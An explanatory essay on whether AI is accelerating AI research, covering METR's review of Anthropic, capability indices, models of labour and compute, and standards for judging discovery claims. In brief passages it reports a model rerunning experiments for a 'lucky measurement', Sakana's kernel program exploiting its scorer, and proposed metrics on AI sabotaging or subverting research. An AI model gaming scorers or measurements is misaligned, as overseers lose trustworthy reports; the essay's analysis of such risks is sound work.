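The tasks were easier to score than most real research. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The experts were better than the agents at judging whether an improvement was real. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

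The test left out the choice of which problem to work on, and models seem to be weaker at that. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from agents with the papers that people in four fields published in 2026, and found that the agents fell well short of the human researchers. This comparison measures agreement with other researchers, so an excellent proposal could score badly because nobody else had thought of it. But METR got a similar result when it asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

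### Looking for a change of slope

An agent that does well in tests may still make little difference to a field. If AI is speeding up a field, discoveries should arrive faster, whether or not anyone credits the AI. In August 2026, METR counted public discoveries over time and looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when it thought the effects of AI might start to show.

In a hypothetical contest, the best time is 100 seconds in January and has been falling by 3 percent a month. At that rate, it will be 83 seconds in July. If AI doubles the pace to 6 percent a month, it will be 69 seconds, and a graph of the best times will bend visibly. If AI speeds up progress by a fifth, to 3.6 percent a month, it will be 80 seconds. One lucky month could produce the same 3-second difference, so a modest acceleration is possible even if the graph has no clear bend.

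The clearest change was in software security, where people and AI systems look for flaws that an attacker could use. The last two columns of this table come from METR's counts, with the 2026 figures scaled up to a full year for the comparison:

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, to date of count | Rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 42 |
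| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 46 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 11 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 1 |

These changes are large, but the extra flaws may matter less than the older ones. Most of the flaws AI found in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, were of low severity. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has grown much more slowly than the total. At Microsoft, AI gets little of the credit for the rise, either because people don't report using it or because something else caused much of the increase.

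METR thought mathematics had probably sped up too. The number of new combinatorics papers posted each month nearly doubled, from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries, so METR also checked five older lists of open problems and found that AI had helped solve three of the problems that year. That was too few to establish a rate, but proofs announced since then, such as OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes equations, have strengthened the case that mathematics has sped up.

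METR found no clear acceleration in seven series that track improvements in algorithms. They cover the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest on CIFAR-10, text compression, two measures of progress in mathematical optimisation, the chess program Stockfish and the exponent for matrix multiplication. In the CIFAR-10 contest, people try to train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as fast as possible on one graphics processor. Hiverge's agent cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 percent, which wasn't unusual in that contest's history. Stockfish had gained about 50 chess rating points a year since 2013 and continued at that rate.

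Some of these series could hardly have shown an acceleration by August. One of the optimisation measures is updated once a year, and nobody had broken the compression record since 2023. Six improvements to the matrix multiplication exponent between 2010 and 2024 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. These limits weaken the seven series as evidence against an acceleration.

The finding for NanoGPT is now out of date. The record training time had reached 67.56 seconds when one set of changes cut it to 39.9, and in October 2026 Brunborg cut it to 6.7. That last cut was larger than all the earlier improvements since January 2025 combined. Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which words tend to follow which phrases in a large collection of text. The model receives the table's most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight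 to give them. Most of the gain comes from standard short phrases and other ordinary text, such as birthday wishes. The hints also help with quotations and book excerpts that occur only a few times in the collection, which a model would otherwise barely memorize.

At METR's rate of $2,500 for each 1 percent, a cut of this size would have cost about $440,000 in human labour. METR intended that rate only for small steps, and the new record shows that it can be badly wrong for large ones. The slope of the NanoGPT record has clearly changed, but that doesn't show that AI caused the change, because a single good idea can have the same effect.

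METR suggested several reasons why finding security flaws had sped up so much more than improving algorithms. One is that more money was available for security work. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing security flaws, while two leading NanoGPT contestants had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing. Language models may also be better suited to finding flaws than to improving algorithms, and some fields keep better records of their discoveries than others.

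Secrecy could matter most for AI research, because a company usually has to announce a security flaw when it fixes it but can keep a cheaper way of training models to itself. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment of its research to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It also limited how much the public version of Fable 5 would help with work such as building the software that trains frontier models, at first without telling users when this happened. Public contests may therefore miss some of the companies' discoveries and understate what the companies' own researchers can do with the same models. But secrecy isn't evidence that AI research is accelerating, since it could hide a small acceleration as easily as a large one.

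## Whether a whole company's research has sped up, 2026

Even if a company keeps its research secret, outsiders can test the models it sells. If the models start improving faster, something at the company has sped up, although the test scores don't show what. In April 2026, Epoch AI and Anthropic each looked for such a change. Later that year, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how large the change was and how much of it AI had caused.

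### From test scores to a rate of progress

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones pass nearly every question. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. Both use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. In a common form of it,

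P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time, a model one unit better does so 73 percent of the time, and a model two units better 88 percent. Each unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, anywhere on the scale. The method can even compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both.

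The slope of a line through the scores over time is the rate of progress. To look for an acceleration, an analyst fits one line up to a chosen date, the breakpoint, and another line after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. The answer depends on which dates the analyst chooses. Suppose an invented company's best model scores 100 points at the start, 106 after 12 months, 114 after 18, 122 after 24, 138 after 30 and 146 after 36. For simplicity, the analyst joins the first and last scores in each period:

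| Baseline, months | Later period, months | Earlier rate, points a year | Later rate, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 24 | 24 to 30 | 16 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 0 to 24 | 24 to 30 | 11 | 32 | 2.9 |
| 12 to 24 | 24 to 36 | 16 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 12 to 24 | 30 to 36 | 16 | 16 | 1.0 |

The company had a slow first year, made one unusually good model in month 30, and then went back to its usual 16 points a year. An analyst who includes the slow year finds a nearly threefold acceleration, while one who starts the later period after the good model finds none. In month 30, nobody could have known whether the latest score was a single jump or the start of faster progress.

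### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, one index of mathematics benchmarks, and another based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 50% of the time.

Epoch AI's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. They used each curve to predict the next six months of scores, then added another data point and repeated. This is a fairer test than fitting old scores, because a flexible curve can usually be made to match past data. The researchers also checked that more frequent releases weren't creating the appearance of acceleration.

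Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines predicted it best, one for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves predicted progress nearly as well, so the evidence that it accelerated is stronger than the evidence for how much. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line did best, but there was only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change. The three measures that showed faster progress rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training.

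This acceleration began in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to do much research. Epoch AI links it to several changes that happened together, including new training methods and more computing power used when models answer. Model capabilities can therefore start improving much faster without AI doing the research. Anyone who credits a later acceleration to AI has to rule out another change of this kind.

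### What Anthropic told the public

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought too small and coarse to reveal much about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. More importantly, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

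METR added that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6, persuaded it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the risk report also relied on material the public couldn't see, such as Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, addressed acceleration. Under the company's policy at the time, a model crossed a threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic intended the threshold to fall early in a feedback loop, before progress became extremely fast.

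The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic fitted two lines to scores from its AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. With Mythos Preview included, the later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic placed the breakpoint between them.

Anthropic uses the index mainly to rule out acceleration by AI. It reasons that if capabilities haven't been improving faster, AI can't have sped them up. This is sensible but not quite conclusive, because AI could be offsetting a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred as good ideas became harder to find. In April, progress on the index had clearly sped up, so the index couldn't rule out acceleration by AI, and Anthropic had to explain the change.

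Anthropic attributed the gains to human research. When its staff followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made large research contributions, they concluded that these claims "have not held up". The dates partly support Anthropic's account. Staff first got wide access to an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the system card came out, so the model can't have contributed much to its own development, though its predecessors could have.

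Anthropic's other evidence was weak. Of 18 employees surveyed, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed them with the respondents, but it didn't do so. Anthropic's automated research tests were no longer useful, because the model beat nearly all of them. On one test, the model made a kernel 399 times as fast, and Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work.

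The decision therefore rested mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement that the model was nowhere near replacing senior researchers. Among the model's weaknesses, Anthropic reported that after finishing one optimisation task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating the same code in the hope of a better measurement. Its notes included the phrase "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". Anthropic acknowledged that it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

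Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four explanations for the jump: a fluke or catching up, a one-off increase in computing power, better skills as an agent, and faster researchers. Only the last would be a sign of the feedback loop. Anthropic's next public model, Opus 4.7, was close to the trend line from before Mythos Preview. That looked more like a one-time jump than a steeper trend, although Opus 4.7 may have been a smaller model.

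### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research by the time of its *Risk Report* (2026) for August. In the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also had access to a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

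METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may well have been accurate, but the criticism is fair because nobody can measure such a ratio precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and readers would naturally have taken Anthropic's wording to mean that the company was safely below its threshold.

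In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on headcount, AI use and training compute. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to the company's internal systems.

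METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

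That interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the scores. When METR tried other reasonable ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic has hardly sped up, while 2.9 would put it well past its threshold.

When METR added models from other developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would make its later progress look too fast. The other is that competitors tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores misleading. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and the result depends heavily on which one is.

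METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speedup, perhaps 80 percent, though it called that figure substantially uncertain. It also thought other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, AI alone has multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. AI would then plausibly be the main cause of the doubling, which would meet Anthropic's threshold as Cotra reads the policy, but not if the policy requires AI alone to double the pace. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, whereas METR compared it with a particular nineteen months. If progress in those months was slower than in Anthropic's best earlier stretch, METR's ratio is too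 high for this purpose.

METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers had seen "signs of life". In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic had considered dramatic acceleration unlikely unless models could replace many senior researchers or had extreme specialised skills. If METR is right, that argument is weaker, because research can speed up a great deal while people still do the most important work.

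METR said the true acceleration might be higher than its estimate if Anthropic was closer to automating its research than METR thought, and lower if non-AI factors had contributed more or the baseline period had been unusually slow. Anthropic's models were also close to the maximum score on many benchmarks, which makes differences between the best models hard to measure. METR was also unsure to what extent faster progress on well-specified tasks carries over to the other things people want from AI.

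The larger problem for outsiders is that Anthropic redacted the evidence most likely to show whether AI had caused the speedup: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Seeing this evidence might not have settled the question, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Even the METR staff on the project weren't unanimous about the doubling, though most of them agreed on it, according to Brinsa.

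METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also depends on companies for access and acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

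### A jump, a steeper slope or a late arrival

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the unreleased models in METR's data continue the steeper line, which rules out a single jump at Mythos Preview with the pace otherwise unchanged. The scores of Anthropic's public models alone fit that simpler explanation. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated ratio to 1.9, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's recent system cards.

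A mixture of the two is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways, and a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. Some of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and may be different versions of the same model, so the graph contains less independent evidence than the number of points suggests. METR's steeper line rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

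Another objection is that something other than AI may have caused the steeper slope. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the industry's 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Reasoning models roughly doubled OpenAI's rate of improvement, and OpenAI then led the industry for a while. Anthropic's rate didn't change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's doubling to AI agents, so perhaps Anthropic's also came from large-scale reasoning training, a year later.

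The AECI scores are consistent with this explanation, because the slope would double and stay steep under either one. This explanation also fits METR's view that non-AI factors were at work in late 2025. But METR had seen internal estimates of algorithmic progress and interviewed the researchers, and still thought AI was the main reason for the current pace. Readers without that evidence can't tell whether METR has an answer to nostalgebraist, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

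An industry can also appear to accelerate when no company has, because a different company has taken the lead. In Todd's example, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the growth rate of their combined revenue rose as Anthropic's share grew. A graph of the best model from any company can likewise steepen when a company that is improving faster takes the lead.

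### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Greenblatt's model connects researchers' productivity to the pace of progress. In the model, software progress grows with research labour to the power 0.55 and experiment compute to the power 0.45.

Greenblatt applied it to claims about Mythos Preview in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He took a fourfold gain to mean that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. With experiment compute unchanged, the model gives

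4^0.55 ≈ 2.1

so software progress would roughly double. He put the effect on AI progress as a whole at about 1.75, because part of that progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly provide. In April he thought the true gain in labour was only about 1.55.

If experiment compute doubles as well, the result is

4^0.55 × 2^0.45 ≈ 2.14 × 1.37 ≈ 2.9

Dividing the credit between the two causes is awkward because they multiply. Counting labour first, it raises progress from 1 to 2.14, which is 59 percent of the total increase. Counting compute first, labour then raises progress from 1.37 to 2.93, which is 81 percent. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition and remove the effect of the order. On that scale, labour's share is

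0.55 × ln 4 / (0.55 × ln 4 + 0.45 × ln 2) ≈ 0.71

or about 71 percent.

Cotra works backwards from METR's doubling to estimate the gain in labour that could have produced it. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on algorithmic improvements that let the same compute achieve more. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 10 points of capability a year, 4 from larger training runs and 6 from better algorithms. If it now gains 20 points and training compute is still growing at the old rate, better algorithms must supply 16, or 2.7 times as many as before. Cotra estimates a factor of about 2.5 to 3 for this step, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

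Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so with compute unchanged, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the necessary gain may be about tenfold, but she stresses that it could be much higher or lower.

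Cotra compares a tenfold gain to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many researchers would help less, because they would get in one another's way. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own rough calculation. But people have a poor record of estimating how much AI speeds up their own work, and two rough figures can match by luck.

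More careful estimates of researchers' uplift are much lower. Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.5 at Anthropic from the rise in code. In Greenblatt's model, with compute unchanged, that uplift speeds up software progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than METR's doubling. Kwa's estimate used figures from the second quarter of 2026, and AI may have helped more by October, but a rise from 2.5 to 10 in a few months would be very large. So either researchers have gained far more than Kwa estimated, or progress hasn't quite doubled, or something besides labour has contributed.

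The answer also depends on the split between algorithms and training compute. If algorithms used to supply 9 of the 10 points instead of 6, they now have to supply 19, about 2.1 times as many. In Greenblatt's model, if we ignore the loss of easy ideas, labour would then have to grow about fourfold instead of sixfold. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress, but the company redacted them, so outsiders can't tell which split is more accurate.

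Final training runs also use only part of a company's computing power. Denain and Wu list other uses, including experiments at various sizes, the production of artificial training data, and models that the company never releases.

### The credit for extra compute

Experiment compute is the basis of Tadepalli's challenge to the 80 percent figure. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and a company that wants to make good use of them will give them K times as much experiment compute. In Greenblatt's model, progress then grows by

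K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

with 55 percent of the gain due to labour and 45 percent to compute, on a logarithmic scale. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary by an AI model, reports how Tadepalli applies this to METR's estimate. Of the 80 percent that METR credited to AI, 44 points stay with AI and 36 go to compute. The other 20 percent remains unexplained.

His argument would also resolve much of the puzzle about researchers' productivity. With experiment compute unchanged, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times the labour. If compute grows in step with labour, doubling progress takes only twice the labour, which is below Kwa's estimate.

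Nobody has published figures showing that Anthropic's experiment compute grew this much. Tadepalli infers it from the company's incentives, from what researchers told METR, and from the fact that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. One researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". People in that position would want more compute, but the quotations don't show that they got it.

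Tadepalli considers several ways in which AI's share could still be as high as METR thought:

- **Expensive compute.** Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them away from training and customers, so each addition may cost more than the last. AI's share returns to 80 percent only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. If labour and compute are also poor substitutes for each other, the share stays below 75 percent even when the marginal cost quadruples.
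- **Slow adjustment.** Anthropic may not have moved its compute quickly enough. To get AI's share back to 80 percent, it would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe of a company that presumably thinks about compute all the time.
- **A bigger role for labour.** An exponent of 0.9 for labour would also rescue METR's figure. But Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on compute for research, which is hard to reconcile with labour mattering nine times as much.

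These are good replies within the model, but they don't replace a measurement. METR's remaining 20 percent might already include some experiment compute, in which case Tadepalli has subtracted it twice. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regularly publishing how AI companies allocate compute. A few years of such figures would show whether experiment compute had grown faster than before, though not why.

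The reason matters because the same growth in compute can belong on either side of the account. In the earlier calculation, labour grew fourfold and experiment compute doubled. Suppose AI caused all of the gain in labour. The doubling of compute could have either of these causes:

| Why compute doubled | Progress without AI | Progress with AI | AI's share of the gain, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
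| It would have doubled anyway | 1.37 | 2.93 | 71 percent |
| The company bought it only because AI had made researchers more productive | 1.00 | 2.93 | 100 percent |

AI deserves no credit for the chips if the company had ordered them two years earlier. But if the company bought them because AI had suddenly given its researchers four times as many ideas worth testing, it would not have bought them without AI. Tadepalli's calculation describes the second situation, yet he credits the speedup to compute. He is right about which resource directly produced the speedup, but METR could still be right about what triggered it.

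Todd points out that AI companies can spend growing revenue on more compute. Revenue from an AI model can therefore fund experiments even if the model doesn't help any researchers. AI is then a cause of the resulting progress, but through sales, whereas Anthropic's threshold is about the automation of research.

A regulator could ignore much of this dispute. In the worked example, a limit that held experiment compute at its old level would cut the speedup from 2.9 to 2.1, whether or not AI was the reason for buying more compute. Tadepalli similarly thinks his analysis favours rules that restrict compute for research. Such a limit would not stop the acceleration in this model, though, because researchers with four times the effective labour would still make progress about twice as fast as before.

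## Standards for judging a new claim

Readers who can't see Anthropic's internal figures still have to judge METR's estimate and similar ones in future. The record of earlier claims suggests nine standards for doing so. All of them need some judgement, because a reader who applied them rigidly would also reject true claims. The claim for AlphaFold 2, one of the most solid, would have failed two of them in December 2020.

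1. Compare with a strong baseline, and tune it as carefully as the new method. DARTS lost most of its lead on text once random search had a proper budget, and tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. The risk is being unfair to young methods. If better settings would put AlphaChip ahead of the San Diego group's much-improved annealing, the group's test missed it.
2. Count the whole budget, including computing, money and human help. Lenat sorted through EURISKO's results about a hundred times, and the *Nature* article on AlphaChip left pre-training out of its comparison. But a reader who insisted on equal budgets would have rejected AlphaFold 2, because DeepMind had far more computing power than its university rivals. Its predictions were accurate whatever they cost.
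3. Publish the number of attempts. Sakana's team reported that one of its three AI-written papers had passed review, but not how many runs it had picked the three from. This matters much less when anyone can check the result. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would be just as valid if it had been the millionth candidate.
4. Search for earlier work before announcing anything. The ten Erdős solutions of October 2025 were already in print. A search that stops at the first match can mislead too, though. Kaporin reached 48 multiplications before AlphaEvolve did, but AlphaEvolve's method was different and turned out to be more useful.
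5. Use a scorer that the system can't exploit. Sakana's kernel program earned enormous speedups from answers that the standard code had left in memory. Some of its other kernels really were faster, and anyone who threw out the whole batch would have lost those.
6. Open the code and logs to outsiders. Luo and colleagues, whose automatic reviewer could detect bad practice only when it had both, recommend that journals and conferences require them. A blind test can sometimes do the same job, as it did for AlphaFold 2, which passed CASP before DeepMind released the code.
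7. Test at the scale of use. The best new optimisers lost most of their lead over AdamW as the models grew. However, few groups can afford a full-size training run, and good ideas often start small. The squared ReLU came out of a search on much smaller models than some that now use it.
8. Divide the credit among AI, people and compute. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever in August 2026, but they also had far more computing power. An exact division may be impossible even when the AI's help was real. Lenat's 60–40 split with EURISKO was a guess, and he may still have been right that neither could have won alone.
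9. Fix the baseline period and the threshold in advance. METR's estimate for Anthropic runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so an analyst who chose the method afterwards could report almost anything in between. But a plan made in advance can miss a change that nobody foresaw. Epoch AI found the acceleration of 2024 by separating reasoning models from the rest, and nobody could have planned that in 2023, before those models came out.

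A discovery claim can hold up even if it fails several of these standards. A correct, new proof is still a discovery even if a cheaper method would have found it. An acceleration claim must meet nearly all of them, because it is a claim about cost, speed and cause.

### How long the tests took

| Claim | Decisive test | Time from claim to test | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems (1950s) | Reruns of surviving versions | About 70 years | A figure that looks about right |
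| EURISKO designed a winning fleet (1981) | None yet, though the code is now public | Over 40 years so far | The win, with the program's share unknown |
| DARTS clearly beats random search (2018) | Random search with a proper budget | Under a year | A fifth of the lead on text, half on images |
| AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes accurately (2020) | A blind contest | None, because the test came first | Nearly all of it |
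| AlphaChip beats annealing and matches experts (2021) | Better annealing against Google's pre-trained network | Over 4 years | Layouts good enough for Google's own chips |
| VeLO needs no tuning and beats its rivals (2022) | An independent set of training tasks | About a year | An optimiser that needs some tuning |
| GNoME found 380,000 new stable crystals (2023) | Chemists' review of the list | Months | A sound method and probably some new compounds |
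| The A-Lab made 41 novel compounds (2023) | Reanalysis of the X-ray patterns | Days for the first doubts, over 2 years for the correction | 36 confirmed samples, perhaps none of them new to science |
| An AI tool led to 44 percent more new materials (2024) | A university inquiry | 6 months | Nothing |
| Sakana's kernels run 10 to 100 times as fast (2025) | Users ran the kernels | About a day | Some smaller speedups |
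| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems (2025) | Comparison with existing papers | Days | A useful literature search |
| The Jacobian conjecture is false (2026) | Direct calculation | Almost none | All of it |

How long it took to test a claim depended mostly on whether outsiders had what they needed to test it, and little on how bold the claim was. Outsiders could time Sakana's kernels the next day, but nobody outside Google could run a TPU block.

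Famous disputes are a biased sample, so the table can't show how often discovery claims fail. Suppose researchers make 1,000 claims and 50 of them are false. Critics dispute 40 of the false ones and, mistakenly, 10 of the true ones. Then 80 percent of the disputed claims are false, compared with 5 percent of all claims. A sample of disputes can also understate the failure rate, because some false claims attract too little interest for anyone to check them.

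### What companies could measure

Most of these tests need information that AI companies keep to themselves. Toner and colleagues write that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", and that the first laws requiring transparency about frontier AI don't focus on the automation of research. They see a risk of strategic surprise, in which research speeds up enormously inside a company and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems are already in use outside it. Researchers often use new models before the public can, so tests of public models will always be somewhat behind.

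Toner and colleagues sort the useful indicators into broad measures of AI capability, benchmarks of AI research skill, and signs of automation inside companies. Chan and colleagues are more specific and propose 14 metrics:

- Experiments would measure how well AI does on research tasks, how AI compares with people and with mixed teams on the same tasks, how often a company's safeguards catch an AI that has been told to sabotage research, how prone models are to misbehave, and how much less compute a fixed test score needs each year.
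- Surveys would ask staff how much AI helps them and how far it takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as which training runs to start.
- Work records would show how researchers spend their time, how much AI-produced work turns out to have defects, and how often AI systems have tried to subvert real research.
- Company figures would cover the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, the division of computing power among different uses, compute's share of research spending, and the actions that AI may take with or without human approval.

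Many of these are about oversight rather than speed. Chan and colleagues are concerned with the gap between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets, which could widen even if progress didn't speed up. For the dispute about Anthropic, the division of computing power would be the most useful because it would show whether experiment compute grew as much as Tadepalli assumes. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could start to work it out from public sources.

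None of the company figures is easy to interpret by itself. Compute's share of spending may rise because AI is replacing researchers, or because the company is ordering chips for a bigger training run. A fall in the number of researchers suggests automation, but a company might well hire more researchers if AI makes them more productive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting the metrics together. If AI is taking part in more high-stakes decisions and its work also has more defects, that is more worrying than either change alone.

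Companies won't want to publish all of this. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some metrics, including how companies divide their computing power, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a speedup at a single company. If one of five equally large companies doubles its pace and the others don't change, the industry average rises by only 20 percent.

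Outside review is another option. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic's redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Such reviews can also lead a company to correct itself. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote in May that it expected the company to update the public version along the lines of its revised review. Mowshowitz favours the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

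### A lower bar for warnings

There is usually time to replicate a scientific finding, but there may not be time to confirm a warning about takeoff. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. That extrapolation may well be wrong, but a test as slow as the one for AlphaChip would produce an answer far too late.

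It therefore helps to ask separately what to believe and what to prepare for. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a takeoff has begun. The analyst then sees a signal, such as a steeper slope in a company's test scores, that would appear in 90 percent of cases where a takeoff has begun and in 30 percent of cases where it hasn't. Out of 1,000 such situations, 200 would be takeoffs, and 180 of those would show the signal. Of the other 800, 240 would show it too. The probability of a takeoff, given the signal, is

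180 / (180 + 240) ≈ 0.43

or about 43 percent. That is too low for anyone to announce a finding. It would take four independent signals of this strength to get from 20 percent to 95 percent, and if one arrived every three months, that would take a year. Real signals are often not independent, either. A new training method could raise a company's benchmark scores and its revenue in the same quarter.

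The result also depends on the 30 percent chance of seeing a steeper slope without a takeoff, as happened in 2024. If that chance were 60 percent, the signal would raise the analyst's belief in a takeoff to only 27 percent.

Deciding on precautions requires one more number, the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose missing a takeoff costs ten times as much as a false alarm. With p as the probability of a takeoff, precautions are worth taking if

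10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is true when p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. The analyst at 43 percent should clearly act. So should the analyst at 20 percent, before seeing any signal at all, which might suggest that the signal was useless. But if the analyst had looked for it and not found it, the probability would have dropped to 20 / 580, or about 3 percent, and the precautions would no longer have been worth their cost. Good measurements can therefore also show when it is safe to relax.

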